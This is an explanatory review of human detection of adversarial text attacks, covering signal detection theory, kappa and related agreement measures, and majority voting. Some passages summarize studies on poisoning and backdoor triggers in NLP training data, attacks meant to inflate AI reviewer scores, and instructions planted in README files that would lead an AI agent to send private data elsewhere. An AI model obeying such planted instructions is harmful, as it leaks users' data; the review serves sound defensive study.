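Signal detection theory predicts that people who expect more attacks should lower their threshold for calling a text attacked, but shouldn't get any better at telling attacked texts from unattacked ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this prediction to test whether the theory fits language models that judge whether a text is AI-written. The models are told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are AI-written. For an ideal judge, the odds that a text is AI-written should be 16 times as high at 80% as at 20%, whatever the text looks like.

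The smaller survey, in which Tonni and colleagues told workers that attacked sentences outnumbered originals, is a human version of this test. With ratings of 4 and 5 counted as "altered", the threshold $c$ fell from 0.78 to 0.57, as predicted. Sensitivity fell from 0.34 to 0.16 with that cutoff and stayed at 0.26 with the looser one. There were so few ratings of originals that this fall could easily be chance, so the results are compatible with the theory but are not a strong test of it. When Tonni and colleagues falsely told workers that attacked sentences were in the minority, the workers became slightly less suspicious, as expected.

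Moderators who are warned that attacks are increasing will probably catch more of them, but they will also reject more ordinary posts. Catching more attacks is therefore not evidence that they have become better at telling the two apart.

### Why the surveys disagree

A $d'$ of about 1 shows much more skill than a $d'$ of about 0.3. The choice of attacks could explain part of the gap, but the gap remains for TextFooler alone. Morris and colleagues and Tonni and colleagues both ran TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and hired experienced crowd workers. Their workers suspected similar shares of the original reviews, 18.6% and 17.1%, if ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion. But Morris's workers suspected 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered, while Tonni's suspected 21%, giving $d'$ values of 1.07 and 0.15 respectively.

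The five-point scale doesn't explain this. Tonni's workers rarely chose "uncertain", and counting every such answer as suspicion raises the 21% only to 31%.

A likelier explanation is that the attacked reviews in the later survey were closer to their originals. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on these reviews, it changed 18.9% of the words on average. The word overlap reported by Tonni and colleagues suggests that their TextFooler reviews differ from the originals in about 8% of the words. In a 20-word review, those rates amount to about four changed words and one or two, respectively. The texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues had about 24% of their words changed, estimated from the midpoint of each size band in their appendix. So the two surveys with high sensitivity also had the heavier edits. The three surveys differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the cause,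 but the pattern is a good reason to report how much of the text had changed alongside any detection rate.

The amount of editing doesn't fully explain how suspicious people find an attack. Dyrmishi's participants suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's, but Tonni's workers found BAE the most suspicious of the four attacks. Its mean rating was 2.68, compared with 2.55 for the misspelling attack and 2.24 for TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues say they aren't sure why the order reversed, and until that is explained, there is no reliable ranking of which attacks people notice.

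### Finding the attacked one of a pair

In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), 31 graduate students with a background in language processing read whole research papers and tried to detect five attacks meant to get better scores from AI reviewers. The students first saw a clean paper next to an attacked one and said which was which, or that they couldn't tell. Then they were given a paper, told that it had been attacked and by which method, and asked to find the edited paragraph.

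| Attack | Couldn't tell | Right, among those who chose | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray punctuation | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| Biblical style | 24% | 73% | 21% |
| TextFooler | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| Misspellings | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| BERT-Attack | 72% | 50% | 8% |

*From Breaking the Reviewer.*

The middle column must leave out the students who couldn't tell, because otherwise some rows would add up to more than 100%. Its percentages are therefore based on few answers. All five rows fit a group of 29 students who each answered once. If so, only eight of them made a choice for BERT-Attack, and four were right. That is too few to show that people are at chance, but the 72% who couldn't tell suggests that the attack is hard to spot.

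Over half of the students couldn't say which of two papers contained misspellings, but nearly everyone found them after learning that they were there and what to look for. In the first test, the students had no reason to read a long paper letter by letter. Knowing about the attack hardly helped with BERT-Attack, because readers have nothing to notice when a substituted word fits its sentence.

### Poisoned training texts

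An attacker can also tamper with a classifier's training data. A few poisoned examples can cause the classifier to mislabel certain texts later. To catch them, a human inspector reads through the data and removes whatever looks wrong. Most of the data is clean, so the inspector is searching for rare items.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 clean ones and asked three people to say which were machine-generated and which human-written. With this mix, someone who called every text clean would be 80% accurate, so the team used a different score, macro F1. For each of the two answers, F1 combines the share of those answers that were right with the share of such texts that the person found:

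$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacked and clean texts. A person who labels every text clean scores 44, and one who labels a random fifth of the texts as attacked scores about 50.

| Poisoned texts | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| With odd inserted words | 81.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
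| With an unusual sentence structure | 65.3 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| The team's own, less conspicuous type | 56.7 | 50.9 | 68.3 |

*Macro F1 of human inspectors, from Gan and colleagues.*

Inspectors were good at spotting words that don't belong, but did no better than random picking at spotting the least conspicuous poison in offensive posts. For comparison, a reader with the hit and false-alarm rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured would score about 66 on this mix. That reader would set aside 58 texts, 24 poisoned and 34 clean.

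One in five is still far higher than in the attack that Gan and colleagues studied, where poisoned texts made up 0.7% or less of each training set. If the same reader inspected a set with 0.7% poison, only about 2% of the texts set aside would be poisoned. In practice, the reader would also stop expecting to find poison, which tends to make people require stronger evidence before setting a text aside and so miss more poisoned texts.

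You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, ran a larger inspection test with seven students, all native English speakers. Each page showed ten poisoned and ten clean film reviews, and the students picked out those that seemed not to belong. They inspected 200 of each in total, so poisoned texts were not rare. The students were also better prepared than most inspectors, because they had already compared originals with poisoned rewrites and completed a practice round with explanations.

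Averaged over ten types of poison, the students still missed 57% of the poisoned texts. The share missed ranged from 22.1%, for a fixed phrase that sticks out of the sentence, to 93.6%, for an ordinary paraphrase. That paraphrase hardly worked as an attack, so the second-highest share, 76.4%, is a fairer maximum. You and Lowd show the students' accuracy on clean texts only as a line in a chart, without a number, so there is no exact false-alarm rate from which to calculate $d'$.

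People seem to be much worse at spotting attacked texts that read smoothly. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students tried to pick the one sample out of five that carried a hidden trigger, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They scored below 20% on two of the attacks and 97.1% on another, but that score fell to 44.1% after the attackers smoothed the wording.

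### Planted instructions and attacks written by language models

Few studies have examined people facing the newer attacks. The most direct is *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), which planted instructions in README files, the pages that explain how to install and use software. An AI agent that followed the instructions would send private data elsewhere. Fifteen participants, mostly from technical fields and all used to reading such files, reviewed three each. They were asked to mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, with no mention of security.

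No participant identified a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews (53.3%) they reported nothing abnormal, and in 18 (40%) they complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other three they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but didn't trace it to the instruction.

The detection rate of zero is much lower than any in the surveys above, but those surveys told people that some of the texts were altered. These participants were looking for unclear writing, and a well-written instruction is not unclear. The result is useful evidence of whether people notice such attacks while doing something else, but it provides very little evidence of whether a moderator could find them after being told to look. Sensitivity can't be calculated because the study has no matching count of suspicions about clean files. With only 45 reviews, the true detection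 rate could also be a few percent.

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 of whether people can spot adversarial texts that a language model has written to fool a classifier. The closest is You and Lowd's test, in which a language model had rewritten most of the poisoned reviews. Other researchers have asked people about quality instead. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), people rated how natural 50 original texts and their attacked versions seemed in each of two datasets. The attacked versions, which a language model had generated, scored slightly higher than the originals, with 4.11 against 3.93 in one dataset and 3.87 against 3.64 in the other.

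Two studies of lie detection found similar results using statements that had been rewritten to mislead a judge about whether they were true. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people rated how realistic original and rewritten statements were, given a summary of the event. The rewritten ones averaged 3.83 and 3.85, and the originals 3.89, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people answered a similar question about rewrites by language models and by humans. Only the human rewrites were rated as fitting the summaries less well than the originals did.

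These ratings can't substitute for a detection rate, because a text can read naturally and still make a careful reader suspicious. The readers in the older surveys mostly saw clumsy synonyms such as "odoriferous", which a language model can avoid. Their $d'$ of about 1 may well overstate how well people would detect attacks written by a current model.

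## Agreement among annotators and Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people judge the same texts, whether or not they are right. Researchers can measure it without knowing which texts a program altered, which they would need to know to calculate a hit rate or $d'$. If reliability among moderators is low, what happens to a post depends on which moderator reads it.

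The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of texts on which two annotators give the same verdict. But annotators also agree by chance. Two who toss coins will agree on about half of the texts, and two who each label a random 10% of the texts as attacked will agree on about 82%, because both will label most texts "unaltered".

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

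$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator gave the same number of "attacked" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

Take two annotators who judge the same 100 texts, with invented results:

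| | B says "attacked" | B says "unaltered" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "attacked" | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A says "unaltered" | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 30 + 40 = 70 texts, so $p_o$ is 0.70. By chance, both would say "attacked" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the texts and "unaltered" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, so their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

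Because $p_e$ depends on how often each annotator says "attacked", kappa can be higher when those rates differ more. Suppose two people agree on 60 of 100 texts. If they call 60 and 70 texts attacked, kappa is 0.13. If they call 60 and 30 texts attacked, kappa is 0.26, because less agreement is expected by chance. This is one of two paradoxes that *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces to Feinstein and Cicchetti. The other, which matters more for attack detection, arises when one answer is rare.

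### Three or more annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. With three, researchers often calculate kappa for each pair and take the average. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in an African language, uses all three pairwise values as well as their average. This is good practice because an average can hide one annotator who disagrees with the others. For example, pairwise kappas of 0.69, 0.12 and 0.12 have the same average as three kappas of 0.31, but in the first case two annotators agree well and the third judges differently.

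Fleiss' kappa handles any number of annotators. For each text, it measures the share of annotator pairs that agree. With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, either all three pairs agree or, if the annotators split two to one, only one pair does. The expected agreement is $p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the share of "attacked" verdicts across all annotators and texts.

Pooling matters when some annotators label more texts as attacked than others do. If three people label 30%, 50% and 70% of the texts as attacked, entirely at random, their average pairwise Cohen's kappa will be about 0 and their Fleiss' kappa about −0.05. Fleiss' kappa counts this difference in rates as disagreement, while Cohen's kappa adjusts for it.

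Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works when some annotators skip some texts, and it can treat a 1 and a 2 on a five-point scale as closer than a 1 and a 5. It is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's because it pools the annotators' rates, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people label every item. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that on complete yes-or-no data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only by a small-sample correction. For three annotators and 120 texts, the correction changes a value of 0.31 by about 0.002.

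### Reading a kappa of 0.31

Rusert reports an average pairwise kappa of 0.31 for three annotators who judged 120 texts, and calls it "fair". That word comes from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which agreement is poor at 0 or below, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended them as a guide. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of studies in which several people read the same scans, found that most of the studies that used kappa relied on these labels, although Landis and Koch had drawn them up for one example in their own paper.

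If annotator B in the table above switched just one verdict to match A's "unaltered", kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.42 and its label would change from "fair" to "moderate". James mentions a proposal to drop universal cut-offs and instead compare each result with a repeat of the same annotation task.

Converting kappa to a percentage of agreement is more informative, but it requires knowing how often the annotators said "attacked". If each said it half of the time, a kappa of 0.31 means that a pair agreed on about 66% of the texts, compared with 50% by chance. If each said it a fifth of the time, the same kappa means that a pair agreed on about 78%, compared with 68% by chance. Three annotators would be unanimous on about 48% of the texts in the first case and 67% in the second, compared with 25% and 52% by chance.

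A kappa from 120 texts is also imprecise. For one pair of annotators and $N$ texts, an approximate standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{N(1-p_e)^2}}$$

With half of the verdicts "attacked", this gives 0.087 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.48, which spans "slight" to "moderate" agreement. With a fifth of the verdicts "attacked", the interval widens to about 0.08 to 0.54. Averaging three pairs narrows it somewhat. But these intervals account only for the choice of texts, and three different annotators might also have given a different kappa. James considers an interval essential when reporting any measure of agreement.

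### When few texts are flagged

In moderation, most posts are probably ordinary, so a careful moderator will flag few of them. Kappa is hardest to interpret in this situation. Suppose two people judge 1,000 texts and each flags 50. They both flag 10 of the texts, each flags 40 that the other passes, and they both pass 910. They agree on 92% of the texts, but their kappa is only 0.16 because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement.

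The same effect appears in medicine. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 times on "yes" and once on "no". Their kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that 27 of the agreements were "yes" and 26 were "no", kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%.

Kappa is zero whenever one annotator gives the same answer every time and the other doesn't, because observed and expected agreement are then identical. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, because the pairs of annotators who checked samples from an automated pipeline judged the vast majority of items correct. The researchers therefore also reported observed agreement and an alternative measure, AC1, both of which showed strong agreement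 at every stage.

AC1 was the statistician Kilem Gwet's answer to this problem. It has the same form as kappa but replaces $p_e$ with $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of texts that the two annotators call attacked. Another alternative, PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), simply sets $p_e$ at 0.5. The three measures give very different results for the pair who each flagged 5% of the texts:

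| Measure | Baseline | Pair who agree on 92% | Two people who each flag 5% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 90.5% | 0.16 | 0 |
| PABAK | 50% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

*Calculated from the formulas.*

### The dispute over AC1

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) sets out the argument for AC1. Cohen's baseline assumes that annotators guess on every text. If two experts pass 95% of the texts because they can see those texts are fine, Cohen's formula still attributes most of their agreement to chance. Gwet's model assumes that annotators guess only occasionally. Everyone labels the easy texts correctly, but on hard texts, a share $r$ of the total, each annotator tosses a coin, so a pair agrees by chance on $r/2$ of all the texts.

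Gwet could not observe $r$ directly, so he estimated it as $4q(1-q)$, reasoning that a more even split of answers is a sign of more guessing and less knowledge. AC1's baseline is half this estimate, or $2q(1-q)$.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa. AC1's term for chance agreement is $2q(1-q)$, but if two people each flag a share $q$ of the texts and their verdicts are unrelated, this is how often they will disagree. AC1 therefore compares an observed agreement with an expected disagreement. As one answer becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, so AC1 should fall for the same observed agreement, but it rises.

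In Vach and Gerke's most striking example, two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of the items. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, since the 10% of items that each rejects don't overlap. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. On the Landis and Koch scale 0.76 would count as "substantial", but Vach and Gerke object to applying the scale to AC1. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had applied it that way in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke regard the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 and keep the labels as a way of whitewashing poor assessment methods. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, with its own labels.

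Westover and colleagues accept Gwet's model but find that AC1 estimates it poorly when agreement is moderate. Because annotators who guess at random disagree half of the time, Westover and colleagues estimate $r$ as twice the observed disagreement. For a pair who agree on 65.5% of the texts and say "attacked" half of the time, AC1 and kappa are both 0.31, while the corrected version of AC1 is 0.47. Their formula for the error in AC1's baseline, $r(1-r)/2$, is right only if all the easy texts have the same correct answer. If the easy texts are evenly mixed, the error is $(1-r)/2$, so the published formula understates the problem they identified.

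The occasional-guessing model assumes that people are right whenever they aren't guessing, and this is its weak point for judging attacks on text. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, people mistook 43% of the attacked reviews for real ones, and there is no reason to think they were guessing each time. Two readers who both overlook a well-chosen synonym agree with each other, and the model counts this as shared knowledge.

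Kappa is also a fair measure for the pair who each flagged 5% of the posts. When one of them flags a post, the other confirms it only one time in five. That is more than the one in twenty expected by chance, but a moderation team could hardly rely on it. Their agreement on the 910 posts that neither flagged is less meaningful, because two people who each flagged 5% of posts at random would agree on almost as many. AC1 would be almost the same for this pair as for the random one.

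Still, a kappa of 0.16 reported alone would hide that the pair disagreed on only 8% of the texts. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting it with the observed agreement, the share of each answer and at least one alternative measure. They warn against choosing afterwards whichever measure looks best.

### How accuracy limits agreement

People who are bad at spotting attacks tend to disagree about them, and under simple assumptions we can calculate by how much. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of attacks. Suppose all annotators have the same hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, and their verdicts are independent of one another both among attacked texts and among unaltered texts.

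Each annotator then calls a share $q = \pi H + (1-\pi)F$ of the texts attacked. Two annotators both say "attacked" on a share $\pi H^2 + (1-\pi)F^2$. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, that share would be $q^2$. The difference between the two simplifies to

$$\pi H^2 + (1-\pi)F^2 - q^2 = \pi(1-\pi)(H-F)^2$$

The pair has the same surplus of texts that both call unaltered, so $p_o - p_e$ is twice this amount. Since $1 - p_e$ is $2q(1-q)$, kappa is

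$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)J^2}{q(1-q)}$$

where $J = H - F$ is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The important part is the square. If half of the texts carry an attack and annotators say "attacked" half of the time, kappa is just $J^2$, and accuracy is $(1+J)/2$:

| Accuracy of each annotator | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
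| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.96 |

*Calculated for an even mix of texts, an even split of answers and independent mistakes.*

Annotators have to be right about nine times in ten for their agreement to count as "substantial". The hit and false-alarm rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured imply a kappa of 0.16, as do those from Morris and colleagues. People with that level of skill would show only "slight" agreement even if they all read carefully and tried hard, so a low kappa is poor evidence of careless work.

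Kappa should be lower still where attacks are rare. If only one post in a hundred carried an attack, people with the rates from Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey would have a kappa of about 0.01, because nearly all of their flags would be false alarms, and independent false alarms seldom fall on the same post.

Real readers don't make their mistakes independently, though. Some unaltered reviews look odd to almost everyone, and some swaps fool almost everyone. For interchangeable annotators, the general formula is

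$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{q(1-q)}$$

where $s$ is the share of all possible annotators who would call a given text attacked, and the variance is taken across texts. Part of that variance comes from the difference between attacked and unaltered texts, and this part is the $\pi(1-\pi)J^2$ in the earlier formula. The rest comes from differences among texts of the same kind, such as an original full of strange words that many readers suspect.

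This extra variance can only raise kappa, so the earlier formula gives a minimum. Annotators who are poor at detecting attacks show low agreement only if they make different mistakes. If they all labeled a text as attacked whenever it contained a typo, and only then, kappa would be 1, even though their accuracy might be no better than chance.

The relationship is more useful for inferring accuracy from kappa, because a low kappa limits how accurate annotators can be. With an even mix of texts and an even split of answers, a kappa of 0.31 means that $J$ is at most 0.56, so the typical annotator is right at most 78% of the time. If some of the agreement comes from shared mistakes, accuracy is lower.

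### Eleven raters and a negative kappa

One experiment measured both accuracy and kappa for people judging attacked texts, so it should allow a test of the formula. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, randomly chose 50 attacked texts and shuffled them with their 50 originals. Eleven raters judged whether a human or a machine had written each text. Their accuracy was 62.1% and their kappa was −0.039.

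If 62.1% is the accuracy over all 100 texts, $J$ is 0.24 and kappa should be at least 0.06. The reported value is lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If 11 raters guessed on all 100 texts, their Fleiss' kappa would usually be within 0.03 of zero. A negative value is also hard to reach, because 11 raters can't all disagree with one another about a yes-or-no question. The average pair must agree on at least 45% of the verdicts (by a formula in Menzner and Leidner), so kappa can't fall below about −0.09 if the answers are evenly split.

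Nguyen-Son and colleagues write that the raters recognized "the adversarial texts" with 62.1% accuracy, which could mean a hit rate on the 50 attacked texts alone. This reading fits the numbers better. If kappa was also calculated on only those texts, which all have the same correct answer, independent raters would have a kappa of about zero. Noise and differences in how suspicious the raters were could push it slightly lower. But a hit rate alone wouldn't show that the raters had any skill. The paper reports neither a false-alarm rate nor the kind of kappa used, so the experiment can't show whether the formula holds.

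Nguyen-Son and colleagues report that their raters scored lower than every automatic detector they compared, and conclude that people need a detector's help. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 97.6%. But most of them had trained on thousands of texts attacked by the same program, PWWS, which often repeats its swaps. On average, each swap in the development texts also appeared in 1,544 training texts. A detector could do well just by memorizing these swaps, while the researchers mention no such training for the raters.

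The team then made a second set of attacked texts in which no swap repeated an earlier one. Detectors that look only at the wording scored between 50.0% and 63.5% on this set, mostly close to guessing. The raters never saw these texts, so it is unknown whether they would have done better. But the result makes it doubtful that the detectors were any better than people at noticing that a sentence reads oddly.

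The team's own detector, SEPP, still scored between 89.6% and 95.9%, because it compares the predictions of several classifiers rather than relying on wording. It looks for a classifier whose prediction differs from the rest, since an attack designed for one classifier often fails against the others. In one film review, PWWS replaced "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius". The target classifier's confidence that the review was negative fell from 87% to 32%, while that of four other classifiers remained between 67% and 89%.

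### Disagreement on a five-point scale

Tonni and colleagues, whose workers rated suspicion from 1 to 5, needed a measure that reflects how far apart ratings are. They collected three ratings for each of 315 sentences and averaged each set's distances from its median. Three identical ratings score 0. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 have a median of 1, so their distances are 0, 0 and 4, and the score is 1.33, the highest possible.

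The average over all 315 sentences was 0.61. All three workers gave the same rating to only 43 sentences, and for 23 sentences at least one worker chose 1 and another chose 5. Three colleagues who rated a separate sample of 75 sentences scored slightly higher, at 0.65.

Tonni and colleagues describe 0.61 as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and the greatest possible disagreement, and see it as a sign that the task is hard but that people share some intuition about it. This comparison makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because random ratings wouldn't produce the greatest possible disagreement. If three workers drew their ratings at random from the survey's overall distribution, their expected score would be about 0.70, and about 25 of the 315 sentences would get three identical ratings.

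The real workers therefore disagreed only about 13% less than they would have by chance, so they shared some intuition, but very little. This reduction is equivalent to a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.13, if disagreement is measured as the distance between ratings. The estimate assumes that the 315 sentences had roughly the same mix of ratings as the whole survey.

Chance also accounts for most of the difference in disagreement between BAE and original sentences. The disagreement score was 0.50 for original sentences, 0.59 for one of the synonym attacks, 0.61 for TextFooler, 0.64 for misspellings and 0.71 for BAE. Tonni and colleagues suggest that BAE and misspellings produce some changes that stand out to some readers and not to others. But workers also spread their ratings of BAE sentences more widely across the scale, which makes chance disagreement more likely. Random ratings would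 score about 0.78 for BAE and 0.59 for originals, a gap of about 0.19, compared with 0.21 in the actual ratings.

Workers' ratings of the original sentences were about 15% closer together than chance would predict. Since no program had altered these sentences, the agreement can't come from detecting attacks. Workers seem to have found some of the same ordinary sentences suspicious, which is the kind of shared mistake that raises kappa without improving accuracy. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 63 originals had three ratings.

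### Fewer categories

Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction annotators have to make. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, attacked programs that score machine translations. Three of the researchers then compared each attacked sentence with the original and judged whether it was as good a translation, worse, or much worse. They had not agreed on guidelines beforehand.

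On the 40 sentences that all three researchers judged, the pairwise kappas were 0.30, 0.35 and 0.37. When the team merged "worse" and "much worse", each kappa rose to 0.64. The researchers mostly agreed that the attack had done damage but disagreed about how much. For example, it isn't obvious how to grade a long sentence in which one crucial word has changed.

The improvement rests on very few sentences, because each researcher put only 3 of the 40 in the "same" category. A kappa of 0.64 therefore means that each pair agreed on two of their three "same" verdicts. If they had agreed on one, kappa would have been 0.28, and if they had agreed on all three, it would have been 1. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, by Poesio and Vieira, offers better evidence that using fewer categories improves agreement. Their annotators classified the 1,412 phrases beginning with "the"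 in 33 newspaper articles. Agreement was 0.63 with a detailed set of categories and 0.76 with only two.

Merging categories can't raise a low kappa on whether a text has been attacked, because that question has only two answers. It might raise kappa on Tonni and colleagues' five-point scale, but the two-category version of those ratings separates attacked from original sentences so poorly that the workers' skill would contribute almost nothing to kappa. With ratings of 4 and 5 counted as "attacked", the formula puts that contribution at about 0.01.

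Leiter and colleagues also had one annotator label 40 sentences twice, with both versions of each sentence in view. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.62 with three categories and 0.88 with two. None of the surveys that asked people whether a text had been attacked reports a similar repeat, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between annotators is a stable difference in judgment and how much would appear if one annotator did the task again.

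## What a majority vote adds and what it hides

When several people disagree about a text, researchers often keep only the majority answer, as Rusert does with three annotators. This gives one human verdict per text, which is easy to compare with the truth or with a detector's output. The majority answer can be better or worse than a typical annotator's, depending on how good the annotators are and whether they make the same mistakes.

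### When voting helps

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed jury decisions in 1785. Suppose three annotators are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Together these come to

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

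| One annotator | Majority of three | Source of the first figure |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 68% | The raters of Nguyen-Son and colleagues |
| 69% | 77% | The surveys by Morris and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues |
| 78% | 88% | The most that a kappa of 0.31 allows, with an even mix of texts and answers |

*Majority figures calculated from the formula.*

A majority vote among three raters adds at most about 10 percentage points to accuracy, but larger panels can add more. If the eleven raters in the study by Nguyen-Son and colleagues had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the weakest detector the paper tested on film reviews.

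When annotators are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single annotator. Three annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35% of the time. Voting can lower accuracy on attacked texts even when annotators' overall accuracy is above 50%, because they may correctly pass most unaltered texts while missing most attacked ones. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), graduate students in machine learning read a mix of original passages and passages that TextFooler had attacked. They flagged 29% of the attacked passages and 6% of the originals. If half the passages were attacked, a reader with those rates would be right 61.5% of the time overall.

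A majority of three such readers, judging independently, would catch only 20% of the attacks and raise false alarms on 1% of the originals, so its accuracy would fall to about 60%. The panel would still distinguish attacks from originals better than one reader does, with a $d'$ of 1.5 instead of 1.0, but it would lose accuracy because it flags too few texts. If one flag out of three were enough, the same readers would catch 64% of the attacks with 17% false alarms, and their accuracy would be 74%. The number of votes required determines how readily the panel flags a text, and a simple majority is not always the best choice.

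### When everyone finds the same texts hard

Condorcet's formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that annotators are right 90% of the time on three fifths of the texts and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 70%. If all the texts were equally difficult, a majority vote of three annotators would be right 78% of the time. Here it is right only 72% of the time, because voting raises accuracy on the easy texts from 90% to 97% but lowers it on the hard ones from 40% to 35%.

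Adding people doesn't fix this. Under the same assumptions, a panel of eleven is right 70% of the time, no better than one person. A very large panel is right only 60% of the time, because it gets all the easy texts right but none of the hard ones.

Real attacks differ at least this much in how often judges notice them. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, seven of ten judges suspected the clumsily edited "paper lean favours qualities" review, but only one of ten suspected the subtler "singular" one. If those shares held for the wider pool of judges, a majority of three would catch the first edit 78% of the time and the second about 3%. A vote also can't correct the shared mistakes that raise kappa without improving accuracy.

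Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), compared individual answers with majority votes. While building a collection of attacked texts for testing language models, they first checked their crowd workers on 100 unaltered examples of each task. The workers had to give the correct label, not spot alterations.

| Task | One worker | Vote | Three independent workers, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
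| Is this film review positive? | 89.2% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 85.6% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 86.4% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

*First two columns of figures from Adversarial GLUE.*

Voting helped on every task, but always by less than the formula predicts for a vote among just three people. With 100 examples per task, any one of these shortfalls could be due to chance. A shortfall on all four tasks suggests that workers found some of the same examples hard, or that some of the official answers are wrong, which voting would not correct.

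### What a split vote means

A majority verdict is the same whether the vote is 2–1 or 3–0. If annotators are equally accurate on attacked and unaltered texts, and half of the texts carry an attack, a 2–1 vote is right exactly as often as a single annotator, because the two opposing votes cancel out. With annotators who are right 69% of the time, 64% of the texts would get a 2–1 vote. The other 36% would get a unanimous vote, which would be right 92% of the time.

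With the rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, the four possible votes mean very different things:

| Annotators who say "attacked" | Chance of an attack if half of the texts carry one | Chance of an attack if one in a hundred does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 18% |
| 2 of 3 | 80% | 4% |
| 1 of 3 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 0 of 3 | 11% | 0.1% |

*Calculated for three independent annotators with a hit rate of 60.33% and a false-alarm rate of 21.43%.*

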